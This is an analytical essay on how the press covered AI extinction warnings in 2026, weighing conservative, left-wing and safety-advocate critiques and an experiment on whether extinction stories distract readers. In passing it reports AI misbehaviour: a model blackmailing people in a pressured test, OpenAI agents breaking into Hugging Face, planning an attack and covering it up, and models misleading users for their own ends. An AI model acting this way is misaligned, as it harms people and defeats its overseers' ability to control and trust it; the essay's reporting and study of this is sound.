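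A study of Fox's coverage since the release of ChatGPT suggests that the network objects less to fear of AI in general than to this particular fear. *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech* (Hansen, 2026) found that Fox mainly presented the risks of AI as a Chinese threat to the nation, as overreach by "the Left" and as a matter for individuals to handle. Hansen calls this a "red-techno scare", a modern form of anti-communism. That label is about as loaded as "doomerism", and someone who worries about Chinese AI could accept the findings without accepting the label.

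### Trump and Sacks

When a reporter asked President Trump in September 2026 whether he had concerns about AI, he answered "I don't have any" and said he worried instead about losing to China, according to Kurtz. A few days later he called the warnings a "hoax" and, in Muir's summary, said the only guardrail AI needs is a high-IQ president. Later in the autumn his language softened more than his policy. Reuters reported in early November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

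The people issuing these warnings could all be wrong, but it is hard to believe that they were all pretending, as a hoax would require. Hubinger and Samuel Marks issued their warnings publicly under their own names, and Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that more than 1,000 employees across the major AI companies had signed a petition in July for a way to slow development.

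David Sacks, a technology investor who chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, told Anthropic and OpenAI on X to stop pretending that they needed permission to slow down and that their motives were purely altruistic. He wrote that they would face enormous liability if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. Other critics whom Kurtz mentions think the two companies want regulation to preserve their lead over smaller rivals.

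One reply to the first point, found in Kurtz's column, is that no American company will want to slow its research unless its competitors do the same. A company that stopped alone would lose its lead and might not make anyone safer. The liability argument also weakens the charge of alarmism, because the companies can face enormous liability only if their products could plausibly cause enormous damage. If Sacks is right about their motives, as he may well be, reporters had good reason to cover the danger, at least of cyberattacks. If self-interest is a reason to discount Amodei, it is also a reason to be careful with Sacks, a technology investor who advises a president determined to win the AI race.

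### Fear as a way to win readers

Critics use the word technopanic when the media and campaigners spread exaggerated public fear of a new technology. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, has applied the idea to AI since 2023. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, Weiss-Blatt complained that respected publications had adopted a tabloid style. TIME, for instance, had printed a piece in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist movement, demanded that governments be willing to bomb rogue data centres. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) argued that the people behind the scare over social media had moved on to AI.

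In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt cites three popular articles as evidence that fear attracts readers. A Microsoft executive said that Roose's story about the Bing chatbot was among the most-read in the history of the Times. An essay calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it came out. A Guardian writer reported that a piece about AI's worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as one about the best cases. The Guardian example comes closest to a fair comparison, but it covers only one pair of articles. The examples show that fear can attract readers, and editors may have noticed this. Ryan Heath, then a reporter at Axios, told Weiss-Blatt that journalists also prefer bad news because congratulating a company on its AI doesn't hold anybody to account.

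Counts of press coverage up to 2024 show that extinction did not dominate it, though it should have years ago if editors chose what to publish by what attracted readers. Nieman Lab presents Weiss-Blatt's claim alongside some of that research. The argument that editors were pursuing readers fits September 2026 better, because Coxon's post had just shown newsrooms how large the audience was.

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sees fear of AI as the latest in a long line of false alarms. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he recalls that the New Republic announced an age of famine in 1964, and that writers in the early 1970s thought the Earth couldn't support four billion people. The world now has eight billion, and obesity is a bigger story than famine. He warns that exaggerated fear leads to bad laws, which will hurt poorer people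 most.

This is a useful reminder that confident predictions often fail. But Lewis makes one exception, for nuclear war, which he thinks did threaten humanity's existence. He doesn't call the fear of it a panic, even though the catastrophe never happened. By his own reasoning, warnings aren't shown to be foolish just because the disaster didn't happen, so he needs a separate argument that AI belongs with the famine forecasts. He mostly assumes that it does, and calls the threat "nonsense with no basis in fact".

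Weiss-Blatt is more persuasive about particular errors. Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* reviews a 2026 documentary in which a researcher says that Anthropic's model learned to blackmail people "on its own". Weiss-Blatt writes that the experimenters put strong pressure on the model and went through hundreds of prompts before they got that result. A contrived test can still expose a real weakness, as a car crash test does, but viewers need to know how it was set up, especially since broadcasters, including CBS's *60 Minutes*, often feature the blackmail result.

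The review also accuses the film of false balance for giving Yudkowsky the same standing as the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. But if academic credentials are the standard, a programme would still have to include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who are both alarmed about advanced AI.

### Who funds the people giving the warnings

Weiss-Blatt's other main complaint is that reporters quote predictions of catastrophe without telling readers about effective altruism and rationalism. The essay for Freethink names three major funders, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype creator Jaan Tallinn and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, and says the press rarely mentions them. It adds that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict regulation of AI, received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. Weiss-Blatt wants journalists to tell readers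 who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for that person's work, but doesn't ask them to reject every warning from these circles.

The request is reasonable, and a reporter could meet it in one sentence. It is less certain that journalists usually leave that sentence out, because Weiss-Blatt gives examples but no count. The essay itself mentions a New York Times Magazine reporter who attended a rationalist workshop in 2016. A researcher could settle this by sampling articles that quote AI safety advocates and counting how many mention the advocates' funding.

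These movements are clearly influential. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, boasted in 2024 that its ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. But that influence makes money a poor explanation for the warnings, since the heads of those companies don't need grants from charities. They seem to have found the arguments convincing, though that doesn't show the arguments are sound.

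Critics looked for the same network behind Coxon. Townhall's *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover* (2026) reports that Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a programme funded by Moskovitz. A Daily Wire commentary that calls the affair "an op" adds that officers of three groups campaigning for AI regulation reposted Coxon's announcement within 15 minutes. Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, had funded each group or its sister organisation.

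Given the order of events, the campaigners' quick response to Coxon's post isn't suspicious. By The Daily Wire's own account, the Wall Street Journal published its exclusive before Coxon posted anything, so campaigners had a reason to be watching. Some of them may also have known in advance, but that would show only that like-minded people had planned an announcement, not that Anthropic was behind it. Coxon denied working with any organisation to promote the post beforehand. *I’m real and these are my real beliefs* (Althouse, 2026) quotes the Washington Post's view that people on the right had called Coxon a plant "with little evidence". The blogger replies that little evidence is still some evidence, and that a denial about what happened before the post doesn't cover what happened after it. That is a fair reading, and it makes the denial consistent with the later report that a communications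 firm offered interviews with Coxon for the following day.

### The dispute over the Tarbell Center

The best-documented funding dispute is over who pays reporters' salaries. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which opened in 2022, places early-career journalists in newsrooms for several months and pays their salaries. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, it had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025, at organisations such as Bloomberg, TIME, the Guardian and NBC News. Its largest donor is Open Philanthropy, the foundation that manages Moskovitz's fortune and now calls itself Coefficient Giving. The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund each gave between $100,000 and $1 million.

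In late 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC reported that OpenAI had issued legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute. According to Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the story, though not about its accuracy, and NBC then quietly added a disclosure. The complaint was fair, because NBC should have told readers about the funding from the start.

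A similar complaint followed TIME's cover story "The AI Tipping Point" in September 2026. Townhall wrote that two of the story's three writers had ties to Tarbell and that the magazine had reportedly not told readers. It also reproduced a post claiming that Moskovitz "controlled" the centre, which goes beyond the evidence, since he is its main funder but it has several other donors.

Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that it "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles", and people at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company said that fellows answer to the editors of the newsroom where they work. Nobody in the dispute has produced an example of a donor changing a story. But a donor can affect the news without changing individual stories. NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs, and a newsroom that gets a free AI reporter while losing other reporters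 will probably devote a larger share of its coverage to AI. The choice of fellows matters too, although Tarbell says it looks for good journalists who understand AI and doesn't consider their ideology.

The Examiner reviewed what the 2025 fellows had written and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent subjects. But most of its examples concern present problems such as chatbots that encourage self-harm, deepfakes, cheating and the energy use of data centres. One of the examples closest to advanced AI risk is that some models tend to mislead users while pursuing their own ends. The review gives no figures and doesn't compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, so it can't show that the money made coverage more alarming. Tani thinks the fellows have produced newsworthy scoops, including some critical of Anthropic, but still advises editors to think twice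 about accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. Semafor, which published that advice, had briefly employed a fellow itself.

AI companies pay for journalism as well. Axios's *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) discloses that OpenAI has helped fund the outlet's expansion into several cities. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI (2026) announced a programme with two journalism schools. The company also bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show. According to The Decoder, the show keeps its editorial independence but reports to OpenAI's head of communications. The Washington Post has a content partnership with OpenAI, as Kurtz noted. The argument for disclosing Moskovitz's money to TIME's readers also applies to OpenAI's ties with the press.

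### Insiders, incidents and alarmed conservatives

Defenders of the coverage reply that reporters didn't invent the warnings. Ghaffary quotes Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Such a warning from a company's own board member is news whether or not he is right. The summer's break-ins are stronger evidence because they don't depend on a forecast.

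Critics can accept all of this and still reject the leap from a hacked website to the end of humanity. The Daily Wire's commentary points out that much critical infrastructure is physically separate from the internet, and complains that Coxon never explained how AI would get from one to the other. In a television appearance that Kurtz describes, Coxon did name hacking, persuasion and biological weapons as possible routes, but naming them does not explain how they would work. The most important disagreement in the dispute is probably whether the break-ins are early signs of something much worse or ordinary security failures, because people's views on that will shape whether they find the September coverage proportionate or hysterical.

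The Daily Wire also claims that the mainstream press would repeat anything it was told, but that claim is much weaker. Ghaffary's article for Bloomberg mentions that many people dismiss such predictions as marketing or as a bid for favourable regulation. *America's great AI freakout has begun*, a syndicated feature in the Hindustan Times, calls the belief that AI will lead to extinction "a fringe opinion among industry experts". The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* put the disagreement in its headline.

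Not all conservatives dismissed the warnings. Megyn Kelly gave Coxon a first long interview, and *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* supported the warning with an NBC poll in which 70% of adults were more worried than excited about AI. The Daily Wire commentary that called the affair an op also described AI systems with goals contrary to human interests as the technology's core risk, and said trustworthy people should put controls in place.

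Still, most of the politicians who responded first were Democrats. The Daily Wire counted 22 governors, senators and representatives who answered Coxon's post with calls to regulate AI, and only three, Ted Cruz, Anna Luna and Nathaniel Moran, were Republicans. A conservative who heard about the warning mainly from Democrats had some reason to suspect a partisan campaign. Althouse shared some of that suspicion, but she also hated to see the issue turn into a fight between left and right.

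## Why do critics of the AI industry say the coverage serves the companies?

Critics of the AI industry, many of them on the left, also found the September 2026 coverage overblown, but they think the AI companies gain from it. They argue that a warning that a product could end the world makes the product look powerful to investors and customers. It also prompts governments to write rules, which the leading firms can help draft and can more easily afford to follow than smaller rivals can. It makes the software seem responsible for whatever goes wrong, although people at the company made the decisions. Finally, it draws attention from the harm AI does now to a possible future catastrophe (the distraction argument). Any of these claims could be true without the others, and few critics make all four.

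### Who makes the argument

Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, calls the advertising effect "criti-hype", a word Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. In Seymour's view, insiders who say their work could kill everyone are also saying that it matters more than anything else and deserves enormous investment. The danger also gives them a reason to continue, because if conscientious people don't build the technology, worse people will.

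Gary Marcus (2026), a prominent sceptic of the AI companies' claims, similarly argues that a decade of talk about extinction has mainly made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists "toss in billions more" each time somebody predicts the end of the world. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, he tells the CNN presenter not to worry about extinction by 2030.

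*AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026), published on 14 September, called the press's obsession with doomsday a misdirection from the collapse of America's public-interest regulators. Ten days later, Bode wrote that talk of doom helps the industry by exaggerating what its software can do, preparing the ground for protectionist laws, distancing executives from their bad decisions, and distracting the public.

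Two writers at The Intercept, an American investigative news site, argued that talk of existential risk distracts from what AI is already being used for. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, set aside what the executives really believe and called existential risk a "highly convenient" subject for them. Lennard found it suspicious that the warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Two weeks later Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complained that politicians and the international media were asking whether rogue AI would end humanity while ignoring what the American military was doing with the technology.

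The charge was common in Europe too. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the British science writer Philip Ball (2026) thought alarm might become "a kind of salesmanship". He also cited Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who says that claims about existential threats can obscure real dangers, whether or not anyone intends it. In France, *L'IA va tous nous tuer* (Prévost, 2026) described a week of media panic that had greatly pleased the industry and called it a failure of journalism. Prévost had already written a book in 2024 on why Silicon Valley "sells" the apocalypse, according to *Foreign Rights*, a catalogue from the publisher Lux Éditeur.

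Cal Newport, a computer science professor at Georgetown University, coined the phrase "doom trolling" for AI companies' habit of telling customers that their products may cause devastation. PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), a June interview about Newport's essay "Dear A.I. Companies: The Doom Trolling Needs to Stop", covers several possible motives. Such talk makes the technology seem important, helps recruit engineers who share the same fears, and may lead to rules that hold back competitors. But Newport thought the main explanation was that people in Silicon Valley simply talk this way and have forgotten how strange it sounds to everyone else.

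Most of these critics don't accuse anybody of lying, and Seymour, Ball and Marcus accept that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger meant what they said. This makes their argument much easier to defend than President Trump's claim of a hoax, because a company can profit from an employee's honest fear. Epelboin (2026), in *L’Humanité détruite par l’IA ?*, goes further and suggests that somebody orchestrated Coxon's alert to protect closed American models from open Chinese ones. The headline says the alert was not at all spontaneous, but the introduction mentions only a "possibility" and a "presumed" aim.

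### What reporters failed to ask

The complaint about the press dates to the 22-word extinction statement of May 2023. Fast Company's *POV* called the coverage "credulous" and said that no outlet had fully uncovered the statement's origins or the motives behind it. It said signatories had gone on television with "schlocky science fiction" and nobody had challenged them, which annoyed researchers who had spent their careers on AI ethics.

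That complaint was partly fair. The organisation behind the statement was publicly known, but readers also needed to know who funded it and why executives would sign a warning about their own products. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes from the pro-technology side, has asked for similar information about the groups that warn of catastrophe.

Ball thinks interviewers repeated the mistake in 2026. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, Coxon pointed to the Hugging Face break-in, and Ball says CNN should then have asked whether that was all. Nor did anyone seem curious about how Hubinger had arrived at 10%. A reporter can ask both questions without deciding how dangerous AI is, so this is the most practical criticism these writers offer. But NPR's Scott Detrow did ask Coxon for specifics and got several minutes of them.

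Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* blames how reporters decide who counts as an expert. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who says that journalists listen wide-eyed to people in the industry, whether they promise paradise or doom, and put outside critics in a "sceptics box". Bode argues that advertising-funded outlets can chase clicks with a doomsday story without ever having to challenge anyone rich, and that words like "corruption" and "deregulation" were missing from the coverage.

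A count of the people reporters quoted that September could confirm or refute Bender's complaint, but nobody has published one. Some warnings also come from outside the industry. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, notes that of three celebrated pioneers of modern AI, only LeCun isn't deeply worried. The other two, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, don't work for AI companies.

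### Do the warnings help to sell AI?

Investment in AI rose enormously while executives were talking about extinction, but that doesn't show that the talk brought in the money. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT made people want to invest in AI, and that the faster development that followed made people worry about where it was heading. If so, investors might have put in just as much without any talk of extinction.

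Some evidence suggests that the warnings hurt the companies. Lennard concedes that AI stocks fell during the September alarm, although oil had reached $100 a barrel that month, so investors had other reasons to worry. LeCun, who thinks the danger is overblown and calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei "deluded", told Forlini that executives' talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He isn't neutral, since he runs an AI company and would like the public to be less frightened. Still, he called the warnings bad marketing even though his low opinion of the doomsayers gave him good reason to call them clever salesmen.

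Newport changed his emphasis as the year went on. In June he told PBS that the companies had "terrified the whole country", which persuaded him that they weren't playing some elaborate game. After Coxon resigned, Newport (2026), in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, read the employees' statements as a shocking admission that they were building something like a weapon of mass destruction and had no intention of stopping. His follow-up, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says that the more he talks to sources close to the companies, the more he thinks belief drives their behaviour. He dismisses superintelligence as a fairy tale, but argues that people who think they are in a race to build it become reckless.

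Newport says Anthropic persuaded the White House and reporters that Mythos, the model it withheld in April 2026, was too dangerous to release, then released it some weeks later with added guardrails. The announcement brought the company attention, but by late June, according to Newport's interviewer on PBS, the administration had barred foreign nationals from using the tool. Newport thought Anthropic had got what it was asking for, but losing foreign customers would hurt its sales. He also said the model was no great advance at finding or exploiting software flaws. That was too dismissive, because a June review by the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, though any gain in finding them was unclear.

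Newport also noticed that executives toned down their predictions of mass white-collar unemployment around the time Anthropic and OpenAI began talking to bankers about going public. If that timing wasn't a coincidence, the companies thought some frightening forecasts were bad for business. He says they then turned to warnings about self-improving AI, which may mean they considered extinction a safer topic with investors than unemployment, or just that they believed more in the risk of extinction.

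A warning can also help one company and hurt its competitors. Coxon's resignation was damning, but Amodei told CNN that Coxon had singled out Anthropic as the most responsible company in the field, IBTimes Australia reports. Anthropic's rivals seem to regard fear as part of its sales pitch. Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* quotes a leaked memo attributed to OpenAI's chief revenue officer, which described Anthropic's message as "built on fear, restriction". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Amodei thinks AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it. A bank that wants a careful supplier might choose Anthropic because of its warnings, even if those warnings make the bank's customers dislike AI altogether.

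The resignations are hard to explain as marketing. A company that loses researchers loses their skills, and Coxon said publicly that both companies he had worked for were gambling with people's lives. Forlini cites a Financial Times report that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have sought counselling or taken time off because they fear their work could cause serious harm. The warnings probably do impress some investors and recruits. Nobody has measured whether that benefit outweighs the lost public goodwill, but LeCun's view looks more plausible than Marcus's on the evidence from September.

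### Do they lead to rules that suit the leading firms?

Rules can favour big companies because many of the costs are fixed. If a licence to build advanced AI cost $20 million a year in paperwork and testing, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend a thousandth of it on the licence, while a start-up with $10 million couldn't afford to apply. David Sacks and other conservatives also suspect that big AI companies want regulation for this reason. But a law that applied only to the largest developers would favour smaller ones, so whether the charge holds depends on what the law says.

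Biddle connects two proposals with the panic, and neither looks like something the companies would have asked for. Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI, which would stop the leading firms' main project. A House bill would require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems. It dates from July, so it was a response to the break-ins and can't have resulted from Coxon's warning.

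On CNN, Amodei asked for more government oversight and said he was uneasy about a few private companies controlling a technology that "belongs to all of us". A cynic can read this as a request for friendly regulation, and nothing Amodei said rules that out. Bode expects protectionist AI laws in 2027, though in September 2026 this was much less certain than he made it sound. If Congress passes a law that exempts the leading companies or burdens only their rivals, he will have a strong case.

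### Who gets the blame for the break-ins?

The complaint about responsibility has better evidence because it concerns events that had already happened. Ball objects to reporters widely describing OpenAI's model as having "gone rogue", like a "silicon serial killer". He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Staff could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. LeCun likewise blamed leaky, badly designed test environments. Newport compared the test to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway and hoping none would crash.

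The language of the official accounts can have the same effect as the headlines. Ball notes that Amodei wrote about AI agents as though they were a natural phenomenon, like a virus, and that the outside report OpenAI commissioned called agents "coordinators" and "recruiters". The linguist Brigitte Nerlich told him that the corporation never appeared in that framing as the party in charge, with standards of conduct to meet. When reporters copy such terms, readers can easily forget that somebody at OpenAI set up the test.

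But the engineers' negligence doesn't make the agents' behaviour less worrying. OpenAI left a security gap, and its agents then planned an attack and tried to cover it up. A full report needs both facts, because readers need the first to know whom to hold responsible and the second to understand why the researchers are alarmed.

Bode overstates the case when he says the software merely did what its makers programmed it to do. He also attributes to Coxon the belief that software could soon gain "full human-level awareness", and describes Hubinger's forecast as about software that "goes sentient". The posts he discusses mention superintelligence and the death of humanity but not awareness, and an AI could be dangerous without being aware, as a virus can.

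### Do extinction stories distract readers?

Leading publications carried the distraction argument within weeks of the 2023 statement. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to critics of the idea of existential risk, quotes an editorial in the journal Nature that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The Washington Post ran a similarly dismissive article a week later. This weakens the claim that the press simply passed on the industry's message, because well-known outlets were also printing the case against it.

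In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested whether extinction stories change what people worry about. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

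The researchers put participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style or political tone wouldn't affect the results.

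Participants then rated statements about the benefits of AI, its existential risks, and its immediate risks, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They answered up to three questions about each kind of outcome. "Capability" meant how likely they thought it was that AI would cause the problem or be able to cause it. "Likelihood" meant the chance of it happening within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it did.

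The table shows how reading the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The values here are corrected for the 69 hypotheses tested across the three studies. Without the correction, three or four would probably have fallen below 0.05 by chance.

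| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
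| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently make them less concerned about present harms. In Study 1, they raised concern about both. The only sign of distraction was the 0.42-point fall in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance and didn't reappear in the larger Study 3. Participants in Study 3 also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

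Participants rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. Nothing could have a larger impact than everyone dying, so some of them probably weren't picturing literal extinction when they answered.

This is good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed supply of worry, so that fear of extinction must displace other fears. But separate ratings let people score everything highly, which a ranking would prevent. Hoes and Gilardi did collect rankings in the first two studies, but they based their test of distraction on the ratings. Their participants also read only a handful of headlines. People who worry about biased software presumably learned about it from earlier reporting. If extinction stories replaced that reporting for several years, the worry might fade, and no short experiment could detect that.

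In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individual readers, but says they do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

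An experiment on campaign messages suggests another way extinction stories could suit AI companies. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that public concern rises when campaigners talk about nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. If that is right, a company that wanted to avoid regulation might prefer the public to discuss extinction. But the study came out ten months before Coxon's resignation, which drew a far larger reaction than anything the study considered.

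### Newsrooms and legislatures

Newspapers and parliaments have less room for competing issues than readers do. A news bulletin with space for six items can't carry a seventh, and a committee that spends its morning on superintelligence has to postpone discussing data centres. The distraction argument is most plausible for news space and parliamentary time, although the evidence for it is also thinnest there.

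Biddle's best example is a story that CNN broke on 18 September. In the spring, an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The American military prepared to intercept the ship by force. The intelligence was false, and Biddle argues that it could have led to a war between nuclear powers, under direct human supervision and without any rogue AI. He thinks the story should have shocked people much more than it did.

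The story was extraordinary, and its timing makes it reasonable to suspect distraction. But Biddle doesn't count how many outlets covered it, and editors may have held back for other reasons, such as difficulty confirming a secret military matter. CNN had also run both this story and Coxon's interview within ten days.

Older counts of coverage partly support the critics. In the 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues, existential risk came up more often than environmental damage, one of the subjects critics most want covered. But economic and political harms came up far more often than either, so extinction was hardly crowding out coverage of present harms. The figures can't show whether editors would have run more stories about data centres if they had run fewer about extinction.

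The timing Lennard points to can also be used against her argument. She says executives wanted to escape the pressure of mass opposition to data centres and bans on AI in classrooms. Those campaigns grew after more than three years of public warnings about extinction, so the warnings can't have been a very effective distraction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* adds that recent company statements show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage a brand.

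Nobody has measured whether legislators neglected present harms because they were busy with future ones. A researcher could compare how many hours of hearings each subject got before and after September 2026, and how many bills on each made progress, but some bills would count for both. For example, a duty to report every break-in by an AI agent would help companies like Hugging Face now and give an early warning if the systems were becoming harder to control.

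### Where the two sets of critics agree

Conservative critics of the coverage and critics of the AI industry make many of the same complaints. Both say that reporters chased clicks, trusted interested sources and ignored those sources' motives. Both suspect that the largest firms want rules to keep out competitors. Both also criticize the New York Times. Bernice Harvey accused it of partisan alarmism, while Bode was annoyed that it had presented Coxon as a brave rebel who would "change everything". According to Forlini, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, and Ball holds much the same view.

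Conservatives mostly say the coverage benefits effective altruists, their donors and politicians who want to regulate, while the industry's critics say it benefits executives and investors. Each side also found reasons to link Coxon to its opponents. Marcus saw people who were apparently on the right calling Coxon a Democratic operative, without real evidence. Bode quoted Coxon's praise on Fox News for Trump's skill as a dealmaker, and complained that no journalist had asked how Coxon voted.

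Both sides would be pleased if the press dropped its extinction stories. Their bigger difference is over what it should report instead. Harvey and Sacks want less support for restrictions on AI and more scrutiny of the people asking for them. Bode, Lennard and Ball want stories about pollution, fraud, stolen creative work, automated decisions in health care and the power of technology companies, and most of those stories would strengthen the case for regulation.

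The industry's critics also don't all agree on what the press should cover instead. In *The Media Coverage of A.I. is Badly Broken w/ Professor Cal Newport*, an interview published by goodkidproductions, Newport said that stories about mass layoffs caused by AI were deeply misleading too. Bode thinks the doomsday story is fiction but accepts that criminals could use AI agents to develop biological weapons or bring down a power grid. Those are advanced AI risks by most definitions, so the doomsday story he rejects is the one in which software turns on humanity by itself.

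Not everyone on the left accepted the sales-pitch explanation. Two days after Coxon resigned, Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* said that critics, mostly on the left, were reflexively dismissing the warnings as more industry nonsense. The writer shared much of their suspicion and thought the insiders' probabilities were closer to late-night student talk than to forecasting, but worried that the dismissal fitted too conveniently with what these critics already believed.

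## Has the press understated the risk, and where has it got facts wrong?

AI safety advocates, meaning researchers and campaigners who think advanced AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe, complain that the press understates that risk. They say reporters ignore the danger until something dramatic happens, cover it heavily for a few weeks and then drop it. They also say reporters treat a serious disagreement among experts as the obsession of a few eccentrics, or as marketing.

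### Does the press only react to dramatic events?

The September 2026 coverage mostly fits this description. The Next Web pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton had raised such concerns in 2023 and Yoshua Bengio in May 2026, before Jacob Coxon did. The size of the reaction and the seniority of the people who joined in set the week apart. Some of the extra attention made sense because the summer's break-ins were new evidence, but they were already public when Coxon resigned.

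The press had also moved on from an earlier resignation, Mrinank Sharma's. In February, Good Morning America spent three and a half minutes on his warning that the world was in peril. But over the first half of the year, loss of human oversight ranked behind cybercrime and misinformation among the AI risks in the news, by CARMA's count.

Journalists and media researchers attribute this pattern to reporters' habits and the pace of AI news, rather than to anything about extinction. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic told Straight Arrow News that reporters rush to cover whatever people are discussing in their social media feeds. Marisa Porto said that new AI products appear too quickly for newsrooms to examine any of them for long, and that even a day's delay can spoil a story. Felix Simon described a "hype cycle" in which wild promises are followed by utopian and dystopian stories, and then, months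 later, by more careful articles as interest fades. If he is right, many people read about AI only when the coverage is at its worst.

The Hugging Face break-in is the best example of the harm this can do. When OpenAI disclosed it in late July, nobody outside the company knew how large it was. The outside investigation a month later showed that it was, as Futrelle puts it, a much bigger deal than anyone had suspected. A reader who followed the story for only a week would have missed the worst of it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, fears that future groups of agents could hide their tracks better and that companies could paper over the problem. She doubts that we will get "such a clear warning shot before it's too late". If she is right, a press that waits for visible incidents could miss the most important ones.

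This is a good argument for more follow-up reporting, but it doesn't show that the press has understated the danger overall.

### A fringe belief?

*Facing ai extinction* (Krueger, 2023) describes a White House briefing at which the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, couldn't suppress her laughter when asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that "literally everyone on Earth will die" because of AI. Advocates can fairly cite this as a sign of how people in power saw the subject, but it is weaker evidence against the press, since someone in the briefing room thought the question worth asking. Krueger, an AI researcher, was mainly complaining about other researchers, many of whom played down the danger.

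But many researchers took the danger seriously when asked to estimate it. The Week's *AI* cites a 2022 survey in which the median expert put the chance of extinction or "severe disempowerment" at 1 in 10. The Hindustan Times feature on America's "AI freakout" called the belief that AI will lead to extinction a fringe opinion among industry experts. That is defensible if it means that few experts think extinction is certain or even likely, but misleading if readers take it to mean that few experts see a serious chance of it.

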